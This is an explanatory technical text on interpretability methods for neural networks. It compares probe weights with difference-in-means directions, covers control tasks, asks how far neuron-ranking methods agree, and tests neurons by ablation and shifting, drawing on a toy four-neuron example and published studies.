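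- The *filter* is the set of weights that best reads the concept out of the activations. A linear probe finds it.
- The *pattern* is the way the activations move when the concept changes. The difference in means finds it.

The two differ because a good probe has to account for whatever besides the concept makes the activations vary. They are related through the noise covariance N, a table of how the neurons vary together among inputs with the same label.

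The derivation is short for a least-squares probe, which minimises the average squared error between its score and the label. A logistic probe finds the same direction if the activations in both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance. In the derivation, Δ is the vector of differences between the two classes in each neuron's mean activation, Σ is the neurons' overall covariance, w is the vector of probe weights, and p is the share of positive examples.

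1. The squared error is smallest when Σw = Cov(h, c), the covariance between the activations and the concept.
2. For a yes-or-no concept, Cov(h, c) = p(1 − p)Δ.
3. The overall variation consists of the variation within each class and the shift between the classes, so Σ = N + p(1 − p)ΔΔᵀ.
4. Putting these together gives Nw = p(1 − p)(1 − Δ·w)Δ. Everything in front of the last Δ is a single number, so it affects the length of the result but not its direction.

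Up to scale, therefore,

w = N⁻¹Δ  and  Δ = Nw.

If B and D each also have independent noise with a variance of 1, the lighting and noise together give each neuron a variance of 17 within each class, and the shared lighting gives them a covariance of 16. The difference in means is 4 for B and 0 for D. Multiplying these differences by N⁻¹ gives weights in the proportion 17 to −16, so D's weight is nearly as large as B's. Multiplying those weights by N gives 17 × 17 − 16 × 16 = 33 for B and 16 × 17 − 17 × 16 = 0 for D, which is proportional to the original differences of 4 and 0.

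If the variance of the independent noise rises from 1 to 100, the pattern doesn't change, but the weights become 116 to −16. D contains no information about the concept in either case. Its weight is now much smaller relative to B's because subtracting D, which still removes lighting from B, also adds more of D's own noise.

A neuron that has nothing to do with the concept can thus have a large weight, and that weight can change when only the noise changes. If the noise is uncorrelated between neurons, a neuron with no difference in means gets no weight, and each other neuron's weight is its difference in means divided by its noise variance. The filter and the pattern are certain to match only if the noise also has the same variance in all neurons.

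The pattern is not always the safer choice. Fel and colleagues assume that the concept varies independently of everything else in the data used to estimate the pattern. When most positive examples are brightly lit, as in the earlier case, the pattern mixes the concept with the lighting. The probe still mostly subtracts D from B, because the lighting also varies within each class and the subtraction removes that variation.

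The distinction between filters and patterns also applies to sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary of directions. For each entry, the part of the network that detects it acts as a filter and the part that writes it back acts as a pattern, so the two can point in different directions.

### Birds and their backgrounds

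Fel and colleagues tested which direction is better for making a classifier ignore a concept. They built a version of Waterbirds, a set of composite photographs for training classifiers to tell land birds from water birds. In their 2,066 training pictures, every land bird appeared on land and every water bird on water, so a classifier could label them all correctly using only the background. The test pictures showed each bird on both backgrounds.

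In one experiment, researchers trained a classifier on activations from DINOv2, an image network they left unchanged, and penalised the classifier for relying on a "background" direction. They found that direction using 64 birds, each pasted onto both types of background. They measured accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird type and background the classifier handled worst. This worst-group accuracy was about 90% when they penalised the difference-in-means direction and about 80% when they penalised the direction of a logistic probe.

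The arithmetic of B and D suggests why. Suppose a classifier reads B and D and should ignore the concept. The probe's direction is B − D, but a classifier barred from using that direction can still read B + D, which equals 18 + 4c + 8e and rises by 4 when the concept appears. The pattern involves only B, so a classifier barred from responding along the pattern can't give B any weight. It can use only D, which carries no information about the concept.

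The researchers also tried a whole family of directions. Each direction maximises

(squared correlation with the concept) × (variance of the activations along it)^γ.

With γ = 0, only the correlation counts, which gives the least-squares probe. With γ = 1, the direction is the difference in means. As γ grows, the direction turns towards whatever varies most in the activations, whether or not it concerns the background. Worst-group accuracy was lowest at γ = 0, with 61% for a linear classifier and 63% for a nonlinear one. Accuracy rose quickly as γ increased, stayed roughly level between 1 and 2, and then declined, so the difference in means was one of several directions that worked about equally well.

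The experiment's conditions favor the difference in means, because each bird appears on both backgrounds and little else differs between the two groups. The logistic probe had only 128 pictures for 384 neurons, so some of its disadvantage may come from having too little data. The experiment also concerns changing a classifier, and the ranking can reverse when the goal is to detect a concept.

### Which direction detects a concept better?

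In the four-neuron network, the difference in means makes a poor detector. Using the differences 1, 4, 1 and 0 as weights gives a score of A + 4B + C. This score is 48 on brightly lit negatives but at most 43 on dimly lit positives. Its AUROC is therefore 0.75, no better than B alone, while a trained probe has an AUROC of 1.

*Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) compared the two on six language models with one to three billion parameters, using 17 concepts, including sarcasm, negation and urgency, and 250 sentence pairs per concept. Henry kept both sentences of a pair in either the training set or the test set, because they were often nearly identical and a probe could otherwise have recognised the twin of a sentence it had trained on.

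| Direction | Mean AUROC on held-out sentences | Share of the 102 cases with an AUROC of exactly 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.998 | 67% |
| Difference in means | 0.965 | 17% |

Comparing perfect scores exaggerates the advantage of logistic regression. In 54 of the 102 cases, the difference in means had an AUROC of at least 0.99, and logistic regression added 0.002 on average. In the 22 cases where the difference in means scored below 0.95, logistic regression added 0.119. Most of those 22 cases involved deception, threat severity, causation or authorization.

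Henry also tested linear discriminant analysis, which computes the filter N⁻¹Δ directly by multiplying the difference in means by the inverse of the noise covariance. Its mean AUROC was 0.997. This suggests that the difference in means does worse mainly because it doesn't account for how the neurons vary together, as with B and D.

The probes had 400 training sentences and between 2,048 and 2,560 neurons. With more neurons than sentences, a linear probe can almost always fit any labels, including random ones, and many different sets of weights fit equally well. The high scores on held-out sentences show that the probes learned something that generalises to similar sentences, but not that any particular set of weights is the right one, since the penalty and other details of training determine which set training produces. Each case also had only 100 held-out sentences, too few to tell an excellent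 detector from a perfect one.

Henry concludes that the difference in means recovers roughly 97% of logistic regression's performance. That figure is the ratio of the two AUROCs, but an uninformative direction has an AUROC of 0.5. Measured from 0.5, the share is about 93%. He also calls the difference in means "unsupervised", but like the probe, it requires labels for which sentences have the concept.

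A difference in means can be unstable. Henry split the sentence pairs into halves and computed the direction from each half. In seven models the two directions agreed closely, with an average cosine similarity of 0.97 (1 means identical), but in Gemma-2-2B the similarity was only 0.76. In a companion paper, he found that probes trained on one half of the Gemma data still classified the other half with AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.999, so the information was present. He estimates that Gemma-2-2B would need about 15 times as many pairs as GPT-2 for an equally stable direction. Before interpreting a direction, researchers could check its stability by computing it on separate halves of the data, which takes little compute.

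### Control tasks

A probe may also succeed because it has learned the task itself, by memorising which words carry which label, as Antverg and Belinkov warned. Dalvi and colleagues used a baseline that shows how accurate memorising can be. It gave every English word its most frequent part of speech, without a neural network, and was 91.6% accurate. The probes scored 93.5% on the translation model and 92.9% on the language model. In two of the 12 comparisons the probe did worse than the baseline, although the paper mentions only one of the two.

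Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to measure a probe's capacity to memorise in 2019. In a control task, each word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it occurs. "Dog" might always be a 7 and "the" always a 3. The labels are about as frequent as in the real task, but they mean nothing, so a probe can only predict them by recognising words. The control-task gap is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones. (Hewitt and Liang call it "selectivity".)

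Durrani and colleagues measured the gap between real-label and random-label accuracy for probes that read all 9,984 neurons of BERT and for probes that read only the highest-ranked ones. They trained a new probe on each smaller group, adding neurons until its accuracy was within half a percentage point of the full probe's. The table gives accuracy in percent. Its random-label figures are the reported accuracies minus the reported gaps.

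| Task | Neurons read | Real labels | Random labels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 9,984 | 96.0 | 81.6 | 14.5 |
| Part of speech | 400 | 95.9 | 64.2 | 31.7 |
| Semantic category | 9,984 | 92.1 | 86.3 | 5.8 |
| Semantic category | 400 | 92.1 | 65.0 | 27.2 |
| Role in the sentence | 9,984 | 92.2 | 84.8 | 7.3 |
| Role in the sentence | 1,500 | 92.4 | 77.3 | 15.1 |

The full probe for semantic categories also reached 86.3% accuracy on meaningless labels, which it could learn only by memorising them, so its accuracy on the real labels is much less convincing. With 400 neurons, the probe was just as accurate on the real labels but far worse at memorising, so its result is better evidence that BERT's activations contain semantic categories.

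A small gap shows that the probe could have memorised the real task, not that it did. The gap also depends on the size of the probe, the amount of training data and the number of labels, so there is no fixed passing value. The control task also can't show whether the probe has recognised the part of speech of a word like "the" or only the word itself, because "the" is always a determiner. Words such as "walk", which can be a noun or a verb, are more informative because the probe has to use the context that the network has added.

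### What high and low accuracy support

High accuracy on new inputs is evidence that a concept is decodable if that accuracy clearly beats simple baselines. In the four-neuron network, a probe that always answers "no" is 90% accurate because only 10% of the inputs are positive. In a real case, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues' Latin probe averaged just over 65% accuracy across grammatical attributes, but always guessing the most common value would have scored the same. Their estimate of the mutual information was close to zero.

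Even a probe that beats its baselines and has a large control-task gap is evidence only that this kind of probe can read the concept from these neurons together. It doesn't show which of the neurons carry the information, since D can receive as much weight as B. It also doesn't show that the network uses the information, since neuron A makes a perfect probe by itself even though the network doesn't use it.

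Low accuracy is even weaker evidence, because the probe may be at fault. Dalvi and colleagues got 94% accuracy from one set of activations without a penalty, but 48% from the same activations with an L1 penalty of 0.01. A linear probe also fails on the two neurons whose matching values signal the concept, although a simple rule reads it without error. To argue that a concept is missing from a layer, researchers would have to show that well-trained nonlinear probes with plenty of data also fail, and even then a stronger probe might succeed.

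## Whether different methods pick the same neurons

Even in the four-neuron network, three methods pick different pairs of neurons for the concept, and no neuron is in all three pairs. The standardised difference in means ranks A and C highest, AUROC ranks A and B highest, and an L1 probe trained on raw activations gives weight only to B and D.

Nobody has a list of the correct neurons for a real network, so researchers evaluate a method by training a classifier on the neurons it selects and measuring the classifier's accuracy, or by checking whether other methods select the same neurons. A method can score well on either test without having found the correct neurons.

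### Good rankings and good classifiers

Researchers who rank neurons with a probe have usually tested the ranking with the same kind of probe. They train the probe on only the top k neurons and report its accuracy. Antverg and Belinkov object that this accuracy depends both on how informative the neurons are and on how well the probe uses them.

Suppose method X's classifier is 90% accurate with the neurons X picks, and method Y's classifier is 85% accurate with the neurons Y picks. If both accuracies stay the same when the classifiers swap neurons, the whole difference comes from the classifiers rather than the neuron rankings.

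Antverg and Belinkov therefore tested seven neuron rankings with both a linear and a Gaussian classifier, using up to 150 neurons. Three rankings came from existing methods: the weights of a linear probe, the greedy search with a Gaussian probe, and Probeless. Three more reversed these, putting the supposedly worst neurons first, and the seventh was random. They repeated the test in 156 cases, each combining a language, a grammatical attribute and one of three layers of multilingual BERT.

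The results fell into three groups:

- In almost half of the cases, every ranking beat the random order, and the random order beat every reversed ranking.
- In a second group, the Gaussian classifier did so well that, beyond a certain number of neurons, it was more accurate with a random or even a reversed ranking than the linear classifier was with its own best neurons.
- In a third group, the Gaussian classifier did so badly that the linear classifier beat it with random or reversed neurons.

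In the second group, someone who compared only accuracies could conclude that a ranking with the worst neurons first was better than one with the best first.

The Gaussian classifier succeeded partly by memorising words, since its control-task gap was smaller than the linear classifier's. Most of the part-of-speech cases were in the second group, and many of the words in those cases, such as pronouns and determiners, are easy to memorise. In the third group, few or none of the informative neurons had bell-shaped activations, so the Gaussian classifier modelled them badly and was sometimes less accurate than always guessing the most common label.

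Holding the classifier fixed allows a fair comparison of the rankings. Both classifiers were significantly more accurate with each of the three rankings than with a random order, so all three tend to put informative neurons first. With small sets of neurons, even the linear classifier did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own, though its own became better as the sets grew. The Probeless ranking usually did worse than the other two.

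Antverg and Belinkov suggest two reasons why the Gaussian ranking stops outperforming the others. The greedy search misses more of the possible combinations as the set of neurons grows, and it tends to leave out informative neurons whose activations don't follow a bell curve.

### Overlap between the three rankings

Antverg and Belinkov also counted how many neurons the top-100 lists had in common. Three random lists would share about 1.7 neurons on average. The three rankings always shared more than that, although two shared neurons would be enough to exceed the random average. The linear ranking and Probeless usually overlapped most, which makes sense because both are designed to find neurons that separate the labels.

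Probeless picked 70 of the same neurons for singular versus plural in Spanish and French, compared with about 13 expected by chance. This overlap is evidence that one method is consistent across languages, not that two methods agree. The Gaussian ranking had almost no overlap across languages.

Two studies can also use different versions of the same method. Dalvi and colleagues merged the weights for several labels by giving each label the same number of places in the ranking. If ten neurons matter for one label and only two for another, each label still gets five of the first ten places, so three unimportant neurons rank above five important ones. Antverg and Belinkov instead ranked neurons by their average absolute weight across the labels.

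### Six methods on three models

*Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* compared six methods on BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R, three language models from 2018 and 2019 with 768 neurons per layer. Three of the methods were Probeless, IoU and the Gaussian ranking. The other three used the weights of logistic probes with an L1, an L2 or a mixed penalty. The researchers searched for neurons separately for each concept, including 20 parts of speech.

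They first tested the usual approach by training an unpenalized linear classifier on the selected neurons. The table gives its average accuracy for parts of speech in BERT. The datasets had equal numbers of positives and negatives, so guessing would score 0.50.

| Number of neurons | Random choice | IoU | Probeless | L1 probe | L2 probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
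| 50 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 70 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

Thirty random neurons gave an accuracy of 0.81, and 100 random neurons did as well as the 30 that Probeless selected. The researchers take this as a sign that the classifier itself learns the task. It could also mean that many neurons carry some information about parts of speech, so a random selection would contain some too. A control task could help distinguish these explanations.

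The researchers also object that a linear classifier favours neurons chosen by linear probes. This bias can't fully explain the results, because the L1 and L2 probes are both linear, yet with 30 neurons the L1 probe scored only 0.01 higher than Probeless.

### Voting on neurons

The researchers proposed measuring agreement instead. They took each method's top 10, 30 and 50 neurons and computed two scores:

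- *Average overlap*: the IoU between a method's list and another method's list, averaged over the other methods. The order of the neurons within a list doesn't matter.
- *NeuronVote*: the IoU between a method's list and a joint list made by the other methods. Each neuron earns points for its place on every other list, with more points for higher places, and the neurons with the most points form the joint list.

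The table gives both scores for parts of speech in BERT, averaged over the three list lengths and three layers.

| Method | Average overlap | NeuronVote |
|---|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.269 | 0.532 |
| Mixed-penalty probe | 0.258 | 0.514 |
| L1 probe | 0.240 | 0.473 |
| L2 probe | 0.177 | 0.362 |
| IoU | 0.156 | 0.365 |
| Gaussian | 0.086 | 0.169 |
| Random | 0.021 | 0.021 |

Every method agreed with the others more than a random list did. Probeless ranked first by average overlap and had the highest NeuronVote in most of the layers tested in the other two models. The L2 probe had the highest accuracy in the classifier test but ranked fourth by average overlap, so the best method differs between the two tests.

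The paper's abstract states that the methods share over 60% of their top neurons, which seems to contradict an average overlap of 0.269. Part of the difference comes from how IoU counts. If two lists of equal length share a fraction q of their neurons, then

IoU = q / (2 − q),

because the shared neurons count only once in the union. Lists that share 60% of their neurons therefore have an IoU of 0.6 / 1.4 = 0.43.

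The rest of the difference comes from averaging over pairs that agree much less. The researchers also computed NeuronVote with a single voter, which makes it the ordinary IoU between two lists. The table gives these scores and, in brackets, the approximate share of neurons in common, calculated from the formula.

| | Mixed | L1 | L2 | IoU | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.52 (69%) | 0.45 (62%) | 0.27 (43%) | 0.27 (43%) | 0.11 (20%) |
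| Mixed | – | 0.52 (68%) | 0.24 (39%) | 0.22 (36%) | 0.10 (18%) |
| L1 | – | – | 0.24 (38%) | 0.20 (33%) | 0.09 (17%) |

Only three pairs share more than 60%, and all three come from the same group of methods: Probeless, the mixed-penalty probe and the L1 probe. The abstract's figure describes that group, not the six methods as a whole. (The five scores for Probeless average 0.33, not 0.269. Counting the random list as a sixth method would give 0.27, so the published averages may include it.)

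Agreement also varied between layers. In BERT, the L1 probe's NeuronVote score fell from 0.545 in layer 6 to 0.395 in layer 12, the last layer, while Probeless's score fell only from 0.550 to 0.515. The researchers attribute the drop to strong correlations between neurons in the last layer. This fits with how an L1 penalty works, since it tends to keep one of several nearly identical neurons almost arbitrarily.

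The average overlaps for the last layer are less trustworthy. For four of the six methods, the appendix gives the same figures for BERT and XLM-R to three decimal places, which is probably a copying error.

### Whether agreement is evidence of correctness

The researchers assume that neurons selected by several methods are more informative, so agreement between methods can indicate that a selection is correct. On this basis, they consider Probeless the most reliable.

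But even if all six methods picked the same neuron, that would not be evidence that the network uses it. They all rely only on activations and labels, and none tests what the rest of the network does with a neuron. In the four-neuron network, most of the scores rank neuron A first, but the next layer doesn't use its output.

The three methods' top-two lists for that network also show how a vote can pick the wrong neurons. AUROC's list, A and B, shares one neuron with each of the others, so its average overlap is 0.33. The lists from the standardised difference and the L1 probe each average 0.17. The vote therefore picks AUROC's list, but the next layer reads B and D, the two neurons on the L1 probe's list.

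Similar methods can also outweigh the others, a risk the researchers acknowledge. Three of the six methods are logistic probes that differ only in their penalties. The L1 and mixed-penalty probes used the same L1 strength, 0.01, so some of their agreement reflects their similar design and isn't independent evidence.

To check for this, the researchers compared Probeless with the mixed-penalty probe using 15 different combinations of voters. Probeless scored higher in 12, including every combination without the L1 probe. The mixed-penalty probe scored higher in the other three, and it led by 0.516 to 0.449 when the L1 probe was the only voter. So similar methods do raise each other's scores, but that doesn't account for Probeless's lead in the combinations without the L1 probe.

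Another possible source of agreement is the scale of the activations. Unless researchers standardise the activations first, both the difference in means and an L1 probe favour neurons with large activations, as they favoured B over A. The study includes a test that bears on this, although the researchers ran it for another purpose. They introduced a method called MeanSelect, which divides the difference in means by the range of the neuron's activations on positives:

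MeanSelect = (mean on positives − mean on negatives) / (highest activation − lowest activation).

| Model and layer | NeuronVote, Probeless | NeuronVote, MeanSelect |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, layer 1 | 0.497 | 0.464 |
| BERT, layer 12 | 0.515 | 0.402 |
| RoBERTa, layer 1 | 0.590 | 0.392 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.580 | 0.328 |
| XLM-R, layer 1 | 0.534 | 0.368 |
| XLM-R, layer 12 | 0.497 | 0.253 |

Correcting for scale reduced agreement in all six cases, and by 31% to 49% in RoBERTa and XLM-R. A drop is expected if a shared bias toward large activations produced some of the agreement. The evidence is inconclusive, though, because the correction uses the range of activations, which depends on only two extreme values and is therefore noisy.

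Disagreement doesn't mean one method is wrong, either. If a layer contains two copies of neuron A, one method may select the first copy and another the second. Their lists have no neurons in common, but both are correct. The researchers accept that different sets of neurons can learn the same concept and that there is no single correct answer, though they think a method is unlikely to find an entirely different set in practice.

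The Gaussian ranking had the lowest agreement of the six methods, which the researchers connect to Antverg and Belinkov's finding that the Gaussian method memorises. But Antverg and Belinkov attributed the memorising to the classifier, and they found that small sets of neurons from the Gaussian ranking were the most useful, even to a linear classifier. The ranking uses a greedy search, which skips neurons that repeat information from those already selected, so its list should differ from those of methods that score each neuron separately. Its low agreement may result from avoiding duplicates, although the two studies used different models and concepts.

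### How the number of neurons changes the result

The best ranking for choosing three neurons may not be the best for choosing 30. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared two selection rules on Pythia-70M, a small language model, at several values of k, the number of neurons chosen. They generated sentences from grammar rules, which gave them exact labels for voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject area.

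The researchers used two rules to select k neurons. The first was to train an L1 probe on all the activations and keep the neurons with the largest weights. The second was to keep the neurons with the largest difference in means. The researchers then trained a new probe on the selected neurons alone and measured the correlation between its score and the correct label.

The L1 rule did better when k was very small, but the difference in means generally overtook it between k = 5 and k = 10. One possible reason is that an L1 probe avoids near-duplicates, which matters most when only a few neurons are selected. The difference in means scores each neuron separately, so its first few picks may carry the same information. An L1 penalty also pushes most weights to or near zero, which leaves little basis for ranking the neurons further down the list.

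This result may not apply to ordinary neurons. Mueller and colleagues call the selected items neurons in one part of the paper, but elsewhere indicate that the k-sparse probes were applied to the entries of sparse autoencoders. The model is also tiny by current standards, and the sentences are much more uniform than ordinary text.

In Antverg and Belinkov's experiment, the better ranking also changed with the number of neurons, but Probeless usually did worse than the linear ranking. The two studies used different models, concepts and probe training methods, so they don't establish a general value of k at which one ranking becomes better than the other. To compare rankings on a new model, researchers would need to test several values of k, using the same classifier for every ranking.

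## Whether the network uses the neurons that were found

To test whether a network uses a neuron, researchers change the neuron's activation while the network is running and observe whether the output changes.

### Removing a neuron and shifting it

Three interventions are common:

- *Ablation to zero*: set the neuron's activation to 0 on every input.
- *Ablation to the mean*: set it to the neuron's average over the probing dataset.
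- *Shifting*: add the difference between the neuron's mean for another class and its mean for the input's own class. The activation still varies from input to input, but around the other class's mean.

Suppose the four-neuron network answers "yes" whenever B − D is above 0, which makes it right on every input. The table shows what happens when someone interferes with one neuron.

| Intervention | Positives answered correctly | Negatives answered correctly | Balanced accuracy |
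|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A set to 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| D set to its mean, 10 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| D set to 0 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| D given its value from another input, chosen at random | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| B set to 0 | 0% | 100% | 50% |

Removing neuron A does not change the network's output, although A detects the concept perfectly. Neuron D has the same average activation whether or not the concept is present, but fixing it at that average lowers the network's accuracy to chance, because the network then computes B − 10, which is positive for every brightly lit input and negative for every dim one.

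Setting D to 0 gives the same balanced accuracy as setting B to 0. The network outputs "yes" for every input when D is 0, because B is always above 0, and "no" for every input when B is 0.

D also seems less important when its replacement value comes from another input. Half of the time, the other input has the same lighting and the answer is correct. When the lighting differs, half of the answers are still correct. Removing D this way therefore lowers accuracy by 25 points, compared with 50 points for a different kind of replacement.

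Morcos and colleagues found that setting filters in image networks to zero did less damage than setting them to their mean. One likely reason is that ReLU neurons are often at zero anyway, while the mean may be a value they rarely take. The researchers also warn that fixing a neuron at a very unlikely value would probably harm performance drastically.

Shifting can give a different result from ablation. B's two means differ by 4, so shifting adds 4 to B. This changes B − D from −2 to 2 for every negative example, so every "no" becomes a "yes". D's two means are equal, so shifting leaves D unchanged and can't show that the network needs it.

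### Overall accuracy and single classes

In 2018, Morcos and colleagues tested whether neurons with a high class selectivity index matter more to a network than other neurons. The index compares a neuron's average activation on its preferred class with its average on the rest. They removed one neuron or filter at a time from three image networks and measured how much the error on test images rose. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so the more selective filters tended to matter less. Nearly all of this negative correlation came from the early layers. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, removing selective filters also did no more damage than removing unselective ones. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective neurons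 might even harm performance, and that studying them to understand networks might be misleading.

Later that year, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, measured accuracy for each class separately. They removed a filter that responded to beds from an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a waterfall filter lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the filters in the last convolutional layer, removing the filter lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, although no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

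These results are compatible with those of Morcos and colleagues, because overall accuracy is an average over all the classes. With 365 classes of equal size, a loss of 23 points in one class lowers the average by only 0.06 points. Zhou and colleagues found that, in the same network, removing a more selective filter hurt overall accuracy less but hurt the worst-affected class more. They also used a filter's selectivity for each class to predict which of the 365 classes its removal would hurt most, with 38% accuracy on networks they had not used to fit the predictor.

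After a neuron is removed, the worst result among 365 classes will usually look bad, even if the neuron has nothing to do with any of them. Zhou and colleagues therefore compared neurons with random directions. To remove a random direction, they rotated the layer's activations onto new axes, set one coordinate to zero and rotated the result back. Removing a neuron hurt its worst-affected class more than removing a random direction did, so chance alone doesn't explain the losses.

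Averaging explains the CIFAR-10 result less well. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so a 23-point loss in one of them would lower overall accuracy by 2.3 points, which is much harder to miss. Averaging also doesn't explain why selective filters would matter less than others.

### Removing many neurons at once

Bau and colleagues removed groups of filters from the last convolutional layer of their VGG-16 scene network, where Network Dissection had found the airplane filter. For each kind of scene, they ranked the layer's 512 filters by how much removing each one reduced accuracy on that scene. They ranked the filters on training images and tested the ranking on other images, so that chance effects in the ranking wouldn't exaggerate the loss of accuracy. The table gives their results for ski resorts.

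| Filters removed | Telling ski resorts from other scenes (chance is 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 scenes (chance is 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing only the top four filters, which responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees, reduced the ski resort figure to 64.0%. The first column is balanced accuracy, which makes the loss look smaller than it is. If the network hardly ever mistakes another scene for a ski resort, 81.4% means that it recognises about 63% of ski resorts, and 53.5% means about 7%.

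The pattern held for other scenes. Removing the 20 most important filters for a scene reduced average accuracy on that scene to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 instead lowered it by only 3.6 points. The second removal is a demanding control because it takes out almost 25 times as many filters.

Bau and colleagues chose the filters by how much damage removing them caused, so their result isn't evidence that class-selective filters are important. A snow filter can matter for recognizing ski resorts, glaciers and igloos without being selective for any one of them. The filters that best matched a human concept tended to be important for many scenes.

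Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, tested whether the neurons that work best in a probe are also the ones a network needs, using four image networks trained on ImageNet. For each class and layer, they sorted the neurons into 16 equal groups by the difference between a neuron's average activation on that class and on other classes, and by its average activation on all images. They trained a linear probe on each group, then set the group's activations to zero and recorded how far the correct class fell in the network's ranking.

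Probes did well both on neurons that were more active for the class and on neurons that were more active for other classes. A probe can use both, since low activation in a neuron of the second kind is evidence for the class. But removing neurons of the second kind didn't stop the network from recognising the class. Removing neurons that were both selective for the class and highly active did the most damage. In one layer of AlexNet, this lowered the rank of "bookcase" by nearly 300 places. For "junco", a small bird, the drop was at most 60 places in any layer.

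How active the neurons were may also explain why Morcos and colleagues found so little damage. Setting a neuron to zero changes almost nothing if it is inactive on nearly every image, even if its class selectivity index is 1. Some of the damage that Hayne and colleagues found may likewise come from the size of the intervention, because zeroing a very active neuron is a larger change than zeroing a less active one. Their score covers only images of the class in question, so it doesn't show whether the network also became worse at recognising other classes.

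A neuron's position in the network also matters. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, removed growing numbers of filters from ResNet-50, an ImageNet network, starting with the most selective. This reduced overall accuracy less than removing filters in random order in the early and middle parts of the network, but more in the last part. Averaging over classes can't easily explain the smaller loss in the earlier layers, because removing many selective filters should hurt many different classes and so lower the average. Selective filters in those layers therefore seem to matter less to the finished network, at least for its overall accuracy.

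### Training networks to be less selective

Leavitt and Morcos object that ablation only shows how a finished network copes without a neuron that was there throughout training. To find out whether networks need selective neurons at all, they added a term to the training objective:

loss = classification error − α × average class selectivity index.

Training minimises the loss, so a negative α pushes selectivity down and a positive α pushes it up. The researchers applied this to every convolutional layer and ran each setting from 20 different random starting points.

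Reducing selectivity in ResNet18, trained on a small version of ImageNet, raised test accuracy by over 2%. In ResNet20, trained on CIFAR-10, cutting selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 did not reduce accuracy, and cutting it by a factor of about 20 reduced accuracy by around 2%. Increasing selectivity reduced accuracy in every network tested. The researchers also checked whether the networks had merely moved the selectivity from single neurons to weighted combinations of neurons, but even the most selective combinations they could find had become less selective.

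*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) concludes from such results that class selectivity in single neurons may mislead researchers trying to understand networks. This conclusion is too strong, because the experiment shows only that a network can learn the task with very little selectivity. An ordinary network may still rely on the selective neurons it has.

Ranadive and colleagues later found that the effect of suppressing selectivity also depends on when in training it is done. In ResNet-50, selectivity rose sharply during the first few passes through the training data, then fell everywhere except in the last part of the network. Suppressing it from the start made the network significantly less accurate, but suppressing it only after the fifth pass made little difference. They suggest that the selective neurons in the earlier layers of a finished network are mostly left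 over from a stage of training when they were useful. This also limits the conclusion of Leavitt and Morcos, who used smaller networks and datasets.

Most of the dispute comes from treating separate questions as one. A selective neuron can be important for one class, unimportant for average accuracy, and unnecessary in a network that has learned without it. Researchers still disagree about which layers and which selective neurons matter, and the answer seems to depend partly on how strongly a neuron activates.

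### Changing the gender of Spanish words

Antverg and Belinkov used interventions to compare their three rankings of neurons in multilingual BERT. The model reads a sentence and predicts each of its words. If a ranking's top neurons carry the grammatical gender that the model uses, changing them should turn a masculine word into its feminine form without otherwise changing its meaning.

They therefore recorded two numbers. The first is the error rate, the share of predictions that are wrong after the intervention. The second counts only errors in which the model predicts the right word in the wrong form. In a test of tense, for example, changing "makes" to "made" counts, but changing it to "make" or "prepared" doesn't.

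Setting neurons to zero had little effect. Antverg and Belinkov could usually remove about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, before the error rate rose. When errors did appear, the model mostly predicted common words such as "and" or, after more removals, meaningless punctuation. The choice of ranking made little difference, and sometimes removing the lowest-ranked neurons first worked better.

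They then shifted the neurons instead:

new activation = old activation + α × (mean for the new label − mean for the old label).

The multiplier α was 8 for the highest-ranked neuron and fell towards 0 for the lowest-ranked neuron in the selected group. After this change to 50 neurons that Probeless had selected for Spanish gender in layer 2, 37% of the predictions were the right word with the wrong gender, and 49% were wrong in total. When the same 50 neurons were set to zero instead, 0% of the predictions were the right word with the wrong gender, and 1% were wrong in total.

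About three quarters of the errors after shifting were therefore intended. Shifting random neurons raised the error rate only slightly, and shifting the lowest-ranked neurons did not change the output. The table shows the share of intended errors for each ranking in layer 2, at the point where shifting more neurons stopped helping. The number of neurons shifted is in brackets.

| Attribute | Linear probe | Gaussian search | Probeless |
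|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish gender | 29% (50) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |
| Spanish number | 28% (110) | 19% (100) | 35% (60) |
| English tense | 39% (60) | 26% (150) | 38% (30) |
| English number | 4% (70) | 2% (60) | 6% (90) |

Probeless usually did best and often needed fewer neurons, although it had been the weakest of the three rankings when Antverg and Belinkov tested them with classifiers. They conclude that Probeless tends to select neurons that the model uses, while a good classifier may rely on information that the model does not use. In XLM-R, another multilingual model, the linear ranking did about as well as Probeless.

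The comparison favours Probeless, however. For an attribute with two labels, Probeless ranks neurons by the difference in means, and the intervention moves each neuron by a multiple of that same difference, so it moves Probeless's top neurons the furthest. In the four-neuron network, a linear probe may select B and D, but the intervention wouldn't move D, so half of that selection would have no effect. Random neurons are also moved less, so they aren't an equal comparison either. Moving each group of neurons by the same total distance would better test which ranking finds the neurons that the model uses.

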